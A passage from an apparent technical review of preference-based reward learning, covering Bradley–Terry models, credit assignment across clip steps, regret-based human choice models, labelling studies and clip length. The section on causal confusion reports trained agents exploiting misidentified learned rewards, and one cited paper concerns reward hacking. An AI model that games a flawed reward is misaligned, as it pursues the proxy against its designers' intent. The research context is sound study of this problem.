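The events also have to recur. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each language-model response usually appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses yield only $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each of $N$ items takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. Reward models need fewer because they predict scores from features that many items share. With linear features, the Bradley–Terry model becomes a logistic regression on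 the difference between the two items' features. In the cup example, the features are the counts of each event. Clip C could correct the score for the reach because the model treated the clean reaches in clips A and C as the same event.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, if people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry pattern exactly. The proof allows fragments of any length. Even a single transition can be compared with an empty fragment, which fixes the constant that comparisons of equal-length fragments leave open. Comparisons of whole trajectories leave one more ambiguity, because they can't distinguish the true reward from one that also adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts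 it when the agent leaves. This ambiguity is harmless, because such bonuses never change which policy is best.

The theorem holds only if people make errors. If people choose B 73% of the time, we can infer that B is worth 1 more than A, whereas if they always picked the better clip, we would learn only that B is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some environments, error-free choices based on partial return never contain enough information to recover the best policies.

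Theory also gives fairly good guarantees for a finite amount of data. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) fit step rewards to trajectories that carry only a total reward, so that the step rewards sum to the totals. They then bound the error in the fitted model's estimate of a new policy's value. The bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of trajectories and grows only polynomially with their length. It requires the data to cover every state and action that the new policy is likely to visit, and to include them often enough. The data needn't contain the same whole trajectories, which would be a far stricter condition. The result extends to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Jia and colleagues conclude that if learning from totals does worse in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms rather than the feedback.

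A number of trajectories that grows polynomially can still be large. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that for trajectories of $H$ steps, the number needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. Having one label per trajectory instead of a reward for each step increases this number by a factor of $H$, which no algorithm can avoid. Their hard case has only two actions and no randomness in how the environment responds, so the increase comes purely from combining many rewards into one number. The dependence on $H$ is the same when the labels are comparisons instead of total rewards.

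All of this assumes that people judge a trajectory by adding up its steps. Ren and Xie also consider a criterion under which a trajectory counts as good only if every step succeeds. The number of trajectories needed for learning can then grow as $2^H$, even with good coverage. Someone who judged the cup robot that way would call A and B equally worthless, and that answer would teach the network almost nothing about either flaw.

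### Events that always occur together

Suppose the bottle stands directly in front of the shelf, so that in every recorded attempt the arm knocks it over on the way to placing the cup. The two events then occur equally often in every clip, so each update changes their estimated rewards by the same amount. Both estimates start at zero, so they stay equal. Since the true rewards are −2 and +2, which sum to zero, the model learns to give 0 to each. Rewards of −2 and +2, or of +5 and −5, would fit the answers just as well.

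More comparisons of such clips can't separate the two events. Jia and colleagues' coverage condition fails here because a policy that places the cup without touching the bottle would visit states that are missing from the data. If the reward model gives 0 to both events, the agent has no incentive to find such a policy. Separating the events takes clips in which the arm either goes around the bottle or knocks it over and then misses the shelf.

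Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show that this can go badly even with plenty of data. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. Known reward functions generated the comparisons, and the models' inputs contained all the information needed to infer those functions. The models correctly predicted 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons.

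The policies trained on these rewards did far worse than policies trained on the true ones:

| Task | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front, so in the data, getting closer to the mouth was nearly the same as moving further in that direction. The reward model learned to reward the direction, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The learned rewards scored these failed policies higher than policies trained on the true reward, so the agents had optimized the rewards they were given.

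Tien and colleagues compared whole trajectories, in which features of the state were correlated as well as events in time, but the same algebra applies. Removing the irrelevant inputs from the reaching task drastically improved the policy. Higher accuracy on held-out comparisons sometimes went with a worse policy. A high test score is poor evidence that the network has credited the right steps, because the test clips contain the same coincidences as the training clips.

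Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a general reason for this. They prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss finds the available model whose choice probabilities come closest, on average, to people's real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The guarantee doesn't cover pairs that never appear, or how a segment's total reward is divided among its steps.

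### The other forty-nine steps

The cup clips contain two events each, while a real clip contains dozens of steps. Suppose two clips have 50 steps each, and every step's true reward varies independently with the same standard deviation $s$. Consider step 17 of each clip. The other 49 steps of both clips, 98 in all, also contribute to the difference between the totals. Independent variances add, so their combined contribution has a standard deviation of

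$$\sqrt{98}\,s \approx 9.9\,s,$$

about ten times the spread of a single step's reward. As far as step 17 is concerned, all of that is noise.

If the rewards follow a bell curve and the person always picks the clip with the higher total, step 17 of the chosen clip is better than step 17 of the rejected clip only 54.5% of the time. For two-step clips, it would be 75%. Averaging about 100 comparisons involving the same kind of step reduces the noise to the spread of a single step's reward, but this assumes that people report the exact difference between the totals, which is more information than a choice alone provides.

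Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because a clumsy policy tends to be clumsy throughout a clip. If all 50 steps of a clip were equally good, every step's predicted reward would be pushed in the right direction. Real clips fall between these two cases, and mixed-quality segments are closer to independence.

Some experiments show the expected effects. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots the rewards that a standard reward model predicts along each segment of a robot-arm task, and they are almost flat. The paper attributes this to the Bradley–Terry loss, which requires only that the preferred trajectory score slightly higher overall. The equal pushes can achieve this by raising the predicted reward of every step in that trajectory a little. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which compared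 full trajectories, suggests that the same problem may have caused the noise in its results.

Taranovic and colleagues measured the effect on the policy. They learned step values from 500 synthetic comparisons on each of ten robot-arm tasks, then trained policies in two ways. One used each step's own value, as most methods do. The other, PAWS, gave every action in a segment the same weight, based on the segment's total. Policies trained on single-step values succeeded 67% or 63% of the time, depending on the type of network, compared with 78% for PAWS. PAWS also agreed better with an expert policy's ranking of segments, but its rank correlation was still low, at 0.22 compared with 0.05 for single-step values.

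This result suggests that the step values were unreliable, but PAWS does not identify which steps mattered. It gives the drop in clip A the same weight as the clean reach. The recorded segments came from four policies of different skill, so good actions mostly occurred alongside other good actions, which suits a method that weights every action in a segment equally. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS works less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions, where accurate step-by-step weights would be preferable.

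### What a mixed pair can reveal

So far, mixed-quality pairs look like a nuisance. There is a good argument on the other side, which starts from Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine unknown quantities. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use it to decide which pairs of language-model responses people should compare. For a reward that is linear in its features, one comparison contributes the matrix

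$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\,\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^\top,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the person picks the first option and $\mathbf{x}$ is the difference between the two options' features. For clips, $\mathbf{x}$ is the difference in event counts. With the events in the order reach, drop, bottle, placing, clip A minus clip B gives $\mathbf{x} = (1, 1, -1, -1)$.

A pair is informative only if both $p(1-p)$ and $\mathbf{x}$ are large. Two nearly identical reaches have $p$ close to 0.5, so $p(1-p)$ is near its maximum, but $\mathbf{x}$ is almost zero and the network learns almost nothing from the answer. Comparing clip C with a clip that has both a knocked bottle and a drop gives a large $\mathbf{x}$, but people would pick C 99.99% of the time, so $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0001. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about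 either player's ability. Clips A and B differ in all four events and still have a $p(1-p)$ of 0.20. So among pairs that produce nearly even choices, only those with offsetting flaws contain much information.

That information is about the gap between A's total reward and B's. If the reward model has already learned from other pairs that a clean reach and a correct placing are worth the same, the answer shows which flaw matters more, the drop or the fallen bottle. Comparing A and B directly is a much more efficient way to learn this than comparing each with a flawless clip. Suppose a designer wants to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5. About 20 answers on the direct comparison would be enough. Comparing the flawless clip C with A and with B, then subtracting, would take nearly 1,600 answers, because people would choose C 99% and 98% of the time respectively, and the estimate would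 depend on the rare answers that favor A or B.

Clear pairs are useful for learning which events are good and which are bad, while mixed pairs are useful for learning how much of one flaw is worth accepting to avoid another. If the model starts from zero and a person prefers C to the clip with both flaws, all four pushes go in the right direction, whereas two went in the wrong direction after the choice between A and B. Pukdee and colleagues likewise find that a reward with large margins between the options is easier to learn.

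Work on a related kind of feedback shows how much the flat part of the logistic curve can hinder learning. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each segment, where the probability of a thumbs-up depends on the segment's total reward. When totals can be far from zero, nearly all the answers are the same, and the reward that the agent loses while learning can grow exponentially with the largest possible total. If people report the total itself, dividing an episode into more segments makes little difference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, found the same contrast for rewards that are linear in features, and proved that no algorithm can avoid the exponential factor. In a comparison, the curve applies to the difference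 between two totals, so two long clips with offsetting flaws stay on its steep part, however large their totals are.

The case for mixed pairs depends on people answering them reliably. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the reward difference by an attention factor $\beta$ before the person chooses, so the information an answer gives about that difference becomes $\beta^2 p(1-p)$. When the choice is close, halving attention cuts the information to roughly a quarter. By this formula, asking about A and B directly would remain more efficient than going through C until attention to the mixed pair fell to about a tenth of normal, assuming people gave the C comparisons their full attention.

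That calculation treats $\beta$ as known. If it isn't, we can't separate attention from reward using answers about a single pair, however many times we ask. An even split between A and B might mean that the two flaws are about equally bad, or that people found the clips too confusing to compare.

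## How people choose between two flawed clips

The calculations in "What one choice teaches the network about each step" rely on the assumption that people add up the rewards inside each clip and usually pick the larger total. This assumption is less reliable for flawed clips because how serious a flaw is often depends on what can happen next. A dropped cup matters much less if the arm can pick it up again, but the reward for the drop is the same either way.

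### Partial return and regret

Knox and colleagues developed the main alternative in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. It requires a number for each state $s$, the optimal value $V^*(s)$, which is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible. In an environment without randomness, the regret of a $k$-step clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big),$$

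where $s_0$ and $s_k$ are its first and last states. The bracket adds the reward collected during the clip to the best that can still follow. Regret is therefore the reward that the agent's actions have thrown away. The choice probability keeps its logistic shape, but people now favour the clip with less regret:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))\big)}.$$

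The paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first clip, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a car loses 1 point for a scrape and 100 for a crash, and that the first car can no longer stop when its clip ends. The first clip has a partial return of 0, because the car has not crashed yet, and the second has a partial return of −1. If people choose by partial return, they pick the first clip 73% of the time. If they choose by regret, they almost always pick the second, because the first clip has a regret of 100 and the second has a regret of 0, since a scrape was the best outcome available.

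Subtracting $V^*(s_0)$ also addresses the problem of comparing clips that start from different states. The regret formula scores a car only on its actions, so it is not penalized for starting in trouble.

In the earlier cup robot example, the true rewards are +2 for a clean reach, −3 for a drop, −2 for a knocked bottle and +2 for a correct placing. The starting scene has a value of 4 because the arm can at best reach cleanly and place the cup correctly. In clip B, the arm knocks the bottle and places the cup correctly, for a total of 0. No further reward is available, so the clip's regret is 4. In clip A, the arm reaches cleanly but drops the cup, for a total of −1. If the cup breaks, A's regret is 5. If it lands upright beside the gripper, the arm can still place it for +2, so A's regret is 3. The probability that a person picks A is then 27% if the cup breaks and 73% if it can still be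 placed. Under partial return, the probability is 27% in both cases.

In an environment with randomness, the regret of a step is $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$, where $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a_t$ and acting optimally afterwards. This version of regret excludes luck, so buying a lottery ticket has positive regret even if the ticket wins, whereas partial return counts the winnings. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the labelling screen can influence which they use.

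Regret does not solve temporal credit assignment. A clip's regret is still a sum over its steps, so one answer still gives every term in the sum the same training signal. The network just has to divide regret among the steps instead of reward.

### What each kind of choice reveals

Suppose people chose between clips by regret and compared every possible pair of a given length infinitely many times. Knox and colleagues prove that their choices would always determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. A clip has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the clips that never lose are exactly those in which the agent acts optimally throughout. Their actions show what to do in each state. Any reward function that reproduces all the choices must rank these same clips highest. The result holds whether or not people make random errors.

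Partial return has no such guarantee. Consider an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning $w$ points or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if $w$ exceeds 10. Someone who always picks the clip with the higher partial return will rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, whether $w$ is 9 or 11, so their choices don't show which action is better. Someone who chooses by regret will rank both outcomes of the gamble above the safe action if $w$ is 11, and below it if $w$ is 9.

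Errors in people's choices would help here, as in the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, but not when episodes can vary in length. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to every reward, and when episode lengths vary, that constant can change which policy is best. Most fine-tuning of language models treats a response as a one-step clip. With one-step clips, choices by partial return also don't show how much to discount later rewards.

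These proofs show what information the answers would contain if people followed each rule. They give a reason to hope that people choose by regret, but no evidence that they do.

### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. It lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. A coin added a point, and a roadblock took one away. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves on practice maps, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. In one pair, one clip showed the van doubling back and then hitting a sheep, and the other showed it running into a roadblock.

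The researchers dropped "can't tell" answers, along with all data from people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They then computed how well each account predicted the answers, after fitting a scale for the rewards:

| Prediction | Average loss | Equivalent probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
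| Guessing 50–50 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss back into a probability. These probabilities show that regret describes people's choices better, but neither formula predicts an individual choice well, even for people who had just learned the exact reward function.

A further test, more directly relevant to flawed clips, used pairs in which one clip's partial return was exactly 1 point lower than the other's and, separately, pairs with a gap of exactly 2. If people judged by partial return alone, their choices would split the same way for every pair in a group. But their choices still had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with how much the van's prospects had improved or worsened between the start and end of the clip. So when partial returns are close, people seem to look at where each clip leads.

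The learned policies differed less than one might expect from the proofs. Both formulas led to near-optimal driving with large sets of answers, but the regret formula succeeded more often with small ones. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to help the partial-return formula. Without that data, it did worse than a van moving at random.

Regret is also harder to compute. The optimal values depend on the reward function, so an exact method would have to solve the whole task again after every update of the reward model. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies in advance and using the best of them to approximate the optimal values. This is manageable on a small grid with a reward that is linear in a few features, but it would be much harder for a robot arm with a camera.

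### What viewers believe about the agent

People may not know what optimal behaviour looks like, which is an obvious objection to the regret account. One participant in the can-sorting study by Lyu and colleagues changed his standard after discovering that the robot could pick up a fallen can. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes people can recognise optimal clips, and that people with little expertise will be less able to. They chose a grid on which bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out from most squares, so their result already comes from people who lacked some of this knowledge.

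Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, take the objection further. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They replace the optimal values in the regret formula with the values the viewer expects, given how competent the viewer thinks the agent will be after training. Suppose a person watching clip A gives the arm a probability $q$ of eventually placing the dropped cup, and a failed attempt carries no penalty. The end of clip A is then worth $2q$, so A scores higher than B if $q$ is above one half and lower if it is below. Two people who value the outcomes identically could choose different clips because they disagree about the arm's skill.

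It isn't obvious how well a labeller should assume the agent will act. A route along a cliff edge is best for a car that drives perfectly but terrible for a clumsy one, so a labeller who assumes perfect driving may teach a clumsy car to drive near cliffs. Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should judge by the best policy the agent can reach with the available comparisons. They prove, for one-step clips and error-free answers, that misjudging an action's value by $\delta$ lowers the final policy's value by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is ten times the misjudgement.

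They also ran simulations on a small grid with cliffs, in which the agent moved at random some of the time and a scripted labeller assumed some rate of random moves. When the agent moved at random half the time, a labeller who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, against −8.5 for one who assumed perfect control. When the agent never moved at random, a labeller who knew this produced 7.9, against 3.5 for one who assumed half its moves were random. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, a labeller who assumed perfect control produced a higher return than one who knew the true rate.

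In the accompanying human study, participants chose between faster and more cautious clips of a simulated car. Beforehand, one group of 46 watched the car overtake safely, a second group of 46 watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group of 46 watched nothing. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious clips more often than those who had seen the safe overtaking, a small but statistically significant difference ($p = 0.015$). Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

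This supports the idea that beliefs about the agent affect choices, but it is weak evidence about flawed clips because every clip showed legal driving. The analysis also kept only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, which excludes the hesitant ones that a pair with offsetting flaws would probably produce.

### Changing people to fit the formula

When a formula doesn't match people's choices, a designer can change the formula or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach on the same kind of delivery grid. They tried to change how participants turned their values into an answer, not the values themselves.

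In one experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or its regret. They weren't told to use this measure, but their choices became significantly more consistent with whichever one they saw. This is a proof of concept rather than a usable method, because computing either measure requires the reward function that the comparisons are used to learn.

Next, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it. With ten people per group, both kinds of training worked on the delivery grid. But when participants trained on the grid and then judged clips from an unfamiliar spaceship game, only training in partial return changed their answers. The researchers suspect that working out regret while learning a new game was too tiring, and participants trained in regret did report more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit,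 because untrained people already fitted the regret formula better than people trained in partial return fitted the partial return formula.

The simplest change was to the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. Each wording had only nine participants. In a version of the grid with tunnels that sent the van to random places, neither reworded question had a significant effect in the intended direction, though one that asked which path people would prefer to start with unintentionally moved answers towards regret.

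The wording of the question could matter a good deal for the cup robot. If the cup in clip A is recoverable, a question about immediate outcomes should favour B, while one about decision-making should favour A. If the question is vague, the designer may collect answers to both questions, and the reward model will fit them as if they all followed one rule.

People trained to choose by partial return gave answers that fitted partial return more closely, but the rewards learned from those answers led to comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information missing from choices by partial return. Such choices can leave the best policy undetermined, even when people make them consistently.

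### Choosing the lesser of two evils

The studies above included both flawed and unflawed clips. *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) looks more closely at how people choose when both options break their own rules. Thirty-one people drew traffic rules for a robot carrying material around an industrial site: one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. They then chose between two routes for the same delivery up to 20 times, with each route's travel time and broken rules listed on the screen.

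All but one participant accepted at least one route that broke more of their rules to get a faster delivery, and people took the alternative route in 44% of choices. They had not realised how much delay their rules would cause. This is a good argument for comparisons, since people learned how much a rule mattered to them only when they saw the delay it caused.

But participants occasionally expressed frustration when both routes contained undesirable behaviour and they had to pick the lesser evil. Some also explained that they had rejected a route because it broke a minor rule and a major rule together. They would have accepted the minor breach alone, but had no way to tell the system so. The system assumed that people add the travel time to a fixed penalty for each broken rule. If the rejected route saved $s$ seconds, the answer therefore implied only that

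$$w_{\text{minor}} + w_{\text{major}} > s,$$

where each $w$ is the delay a person would accept to avoid breaking that rule. The inequality doesn't show whether the minor penalty alone exceeds $s$. This is the same ambiguity as in the cup clips, and here the participants themselves complained about it.

For at least four of the 31 participants, no set of fixed penalties could explain all their answers. They may have made mistakes, changed their minds or used a rule that doesn't add up penalties. The participants saw static routes with every breach listed in writing, so they could not have missed a flaw the way a viewer of a short video might. Most were connected with one university's engineering faculty. The reports of frustration come from written comments, and there is no count of how many people felt it or how often.

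Cao and colleagues found weaker evidence of a similar kind when volunteers compared clips of a robot opening a window. In pairs like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the clip with the *lower* total reward, even though the screen displayed both totals. Cao and colleagues' explanation is that a clip can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. The study had only five volunteers, and the paper gives no count of such pairs.

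It's also unclear whether the volunteers weighed the same flaws differently or noticed flaws that the reward left out. The reward in this task depends on how far the window has moved and how close the gripper is to the handle. It has no term for clumsy movement, so a clip with a large visible flaw could have received a perfect score. Still, it is striking that most volunteers went against the displayed numbers, given how readily such numbers swayed people on the delivery grid.

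None of these studies isolates pairs with offsetting flaws. The delivery study comes closest, with groups of pairs that have the same gap in partial return. But its researchers chose the pairs by that gap alone, and two almost identical drives can have the same gap as two drives with quite different mistakes. A direct test would hold the gap constant, vary how different the clips' flaws are, and show each pair to the same person several times. Shubatt and Yang ran roughly this kind of test with written options such as lotteries. With video, researchers would also have to check that people had seen both flaws.

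### Several criteria at once

Flawed clips are often hard to compare because each is better by a different standard. The cup is placed in clip B, but the bottle stays standing only in clip A. A reward model combines both standards into one number, which requires fixing how much a placed cup counts relative to a fallen bottle.

Labellers may disagree about how much one flaw matters relative to another. Suppose one clip finishes the task but causes damage, and the other avoids damage but leaves the task unfinished. If half the labellers care mostly about finishing the task and the other half about avoiding damage, their answers split evenly between the clips. The same split would result if every labeller were undecided. The Bradley–Terry model fits equal total rewards to the two clips in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to question the same people repeatedly and record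 who gave which answer.

Even one person may not trade one quality for another at a fixed rate. In the driving example from Zhang and colleagues, which comes from 2020 work by Bhatia and colleagues, people who consider comfort and speed together may prefer a blend of the comfortable policy and the fast one to either policy alone. No reward that adds a multiple of comfort to a multiple of speed can express this preference, because the score of a blend halfway between two policies is also halfway between their scores. The reward would need diminishing returns, so that the first gain in comfort counts for more than the last. A neural network can learn such a reward, but only if people compare enough moderate clips as well as extreme ones.

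Some ways of choosing fit no total at all. Suppose a person judges clips on speed, care and neatness, and picks whichever is better on at least two of the three. The table ranks three clips from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| Clip | Speed | Care | Neatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Y beats X on care and neatness, Z beats Y on speed and neatness, and X beats Z on speed and care. If people pick the clip that wins on more criteria, their choices form a cycle, and no assignment of totals can reproduce them, however large the network is. We don't know whether people choose between robot clips this way, but if they do, more data would not improve the fit. Bhatia and colleagues propose asking about each criterion separately, which belongs with the methods in "Asking people for more than one choice per pair".

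### Imperfect scripted teachers

Because human answers are slow to collect, researchers often use software to simulate people who answer imperfectly. *B-Pref* provides the standard set of simulated teachers, made up of a perfect teacher and five variants that each differ from it in one way. The table shows how each one responds to clips A and B, whose true totals are −1 and 0.

| Teacher | How it answers | Answer on A and B |
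|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the higher total | B |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities | B about 73% of the time |
| Mistake | Picks the higher total, then reverses a fixed share of answers at random | B, unless reversed |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold | None if the threshold is above 0, otherwise B |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close enough | Tie if the threshold is above 1, otherwise B |
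| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight | B |

The skipping teacher simulates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip and so skips the pair. These pairs often contain the most serious flaws, and skipping them gives the reward model no information about which flaw is worse.

Cao and colleagues point out that stochastic and mistaken teachers make different errors. A stochastic teacher errs mostly when the two clips' total rewards are close. A mistaken teacher is as likely to get an easy pair wrong as a hard one, so it gives answers that no reward function can explain.

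The myopic teacher imitates a viewer who remembers the end of a clip best. It replaces the plain total with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_t,$$

where $\gamma$ is now a number below 1 that sets how quickly the weight of earlier steps fades. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and one step per event, clip B scores $0.5 \times (-2) + 2 = 1$. Reverse its events, so that the arm places the cup and then knocks over the bottle, and the score falls to $0.5 \times 2 - 2 = -1$. Both versions have the same plain total. A reward model that adds up unweighted steps cannot reproduce the preference for the happy ending if the steps look the same in both orders, so it may overvalue whatever tends to happen late in a clip.

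*B-Pref* suggests that a human teacher *may* have this habit, and sets its strength by hand rather than fitting it to people's answers. It also cautions that any single variant may fail to match real behaviour, though researchers can combine variants.

The delivery study points to a different omission, which is that all six teachers judge only the rewards inside the clip and ignore what the agent could still achieve afterwards. If the dropped cup is recoverable, a person who chooses by regret will usually pick clip A, but none of the six teachers will favour it. An algorithm can therefore do well with every teacher in the benchmark and still misinterpret the choice of a person who was thinking about the few seconds after the clip.

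## How long the compared clips should be

Shorter clips are less likely to mix good and bad behaviour, but they hide context. If a clip ends when a robot arm drops a cup, the viewer has to guess whether the arm could have picked it up again. Many short clips also show nothing worth judging, and viewers have to make more comparisons to cover the same amount of behaviour. A longer clip would show what happened after the drop, but it would also give the arm time to make more mistakes, and the viewer's one choice would have to cover them all.

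A rough model shows how quickly these things change with length. Suppose good events and bad events each happen at random, once every ten seconds on average, and take no time:

| Clip length | Comparisons needed to cover a minute of behaviour | Clips with both good and bad events | Pairs in which nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame (1/15 s) | 450 | under 0.01% | 97% |
| 1.5 s | 20 | 2% | 55% |
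| 5 s | 6 | 15% | 14% |
| 10 s | 3 | 40% | 2% |
| 30 s | 1 | 90% | under 0.01% |

A very short clip may also show only part of an event. Cutting clips A and B in half would separate the clean reach from the drop, and the knocked bottle from the correct placing. A person could then compare only the two flaws, the drop and the knocked bottle. But the clip of the clean reach would end before anyone could tell whether the grip would hold.

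### Clip length in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested clips of a single time step, but only on the robot tasks, because their Atari reward model needs several consecutive frames as input. These clips did much worse, and the team estimated that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. They did worse because each answer covered too little behaviour. Human confusion can't explain the gap, since a scripted teacher gave the answers in this test.

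With human raters, the team found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. Raters needed a while to understand what was going on, even in a short clip. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in line with the length of the clip, and the team tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

That rule makes sense if the goal is to learn as much as possible from each hour of human time. Up to the chosen length, extra frames make the rater's answer more useful and add almost no judging time. Beyond it, doubling a clip's length about doubles the time needed to judge it but less than doubles its usefulness.

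The resulting clips lasted 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds on Atari (25 steps). So clips that are equally easy to watch can pose quite different problems for the reward model, which may have to infer rewards for four times as many steps from a single comparison.

On Atari, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. Raters also had to play each game for five minutes before comparing clips, because short clips often didn't make clear what the game was about. If the agent had already died before a clip began, raters were to treat its performance as average.

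Qbert is the best example of what short clips may hide from human raters. The agent never got past the first level with human answers, but synthetic answers about clips of the same length eventually brought it close to the performance of training on the true reward. The clips therefore held enough information for a teacher that had access to the score, which fits the team's suspicion that the clips confused human raters. But there was only one run with human answers, and the team didn't report trying longer Qbert clips.

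Very short clips also produce uninformative ties. In Atari games with rare rewards, both clips in a pair often scored zero, and the scripted teacher labeled them equal. Ties never made up a large majority of the answers, and Christiano and colleagues attribute this to comparing clips instead of single states.

### Counting what happens after the clip

*SP3O* offers a more formal account of the trade-off. Its algorithm trains a policy directly from comparisons of clips, without fitting a reward model. It assumes that a viewer scores a clip of $L$ steps by adding up the rewards and then counting what the agent will probably achieve from the last step onwards:

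$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{L-1}\,\hat{Q}(s_L, a_L).$$

The probability of choosing one clip over another is the usual logistic function of the difference between their scores. Here $\gamma$ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward, and $\hat{Q}(s_L, a_L)$ is the viewer's estimate of the total reward from the last step onwards if the agent keeps behaving as it has. The estimate may be wrong by up to $\nu$ in either direction.

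This model is between partial return and regret, because the viewer considers what will happen after the clip but only has to extrapolate from what the agent does in it. For example, someone watching two robots at the same average distance from a target would prefer the one moving towards it over the one moving away.

If viewers' estimates were exact, cutting trajectories into clips would do no harm in principle. *SP3O* proves that comparing clips from the current policy would then change the policy in the same direction as the original objective, up to a constant factor, because the value of the last step accounts for everything the cut removed.

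Real viewers misjudge the future, and the size of the resulting error depends on the clip's length. Suppose viewers watch $N$ time steps in total and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. With probability $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of the policy on these clips is at most

$$\nu\,\gamma^{L-1} + \frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The square-root term grows with $L$ because a fixed viewing budget covers fewer clips when they are longer, so the average is noisier. The term with $\nu$ shrinks with $L$ because the viewer's guess about the future applies to a later point, which is discounted more.

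*SP3O* concludes that the best length balances the two errors, but by this formula the best length isn't always in the middle. For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\nu = 20$, so that the largest possible total reward is 100. The bound is then lowest for single steps when $N = 10{,}000$, at about 230 steps when $N = 100{,}000$, and at about 370 when $N$ is a million. Short clips are therefore better when the budget is small, because noise outweighs everything else.

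The formula also assumes that $\nu$ is the same for every clip length. But a person who has watched a clumsy arm for ten seconds can predict what it will do next much better than someone who has seen only one step. The bound leaves out this advantage of longer clips. It also leaves out an advantage of shorter ones, because it has no term for the difficulty of weighing several good and bad events at once.

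*SP3O* tested clip length on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with episodes of 1,000 steps. The experiment covered eight lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. The best length rose steadily with the budget, as the bound predicts.

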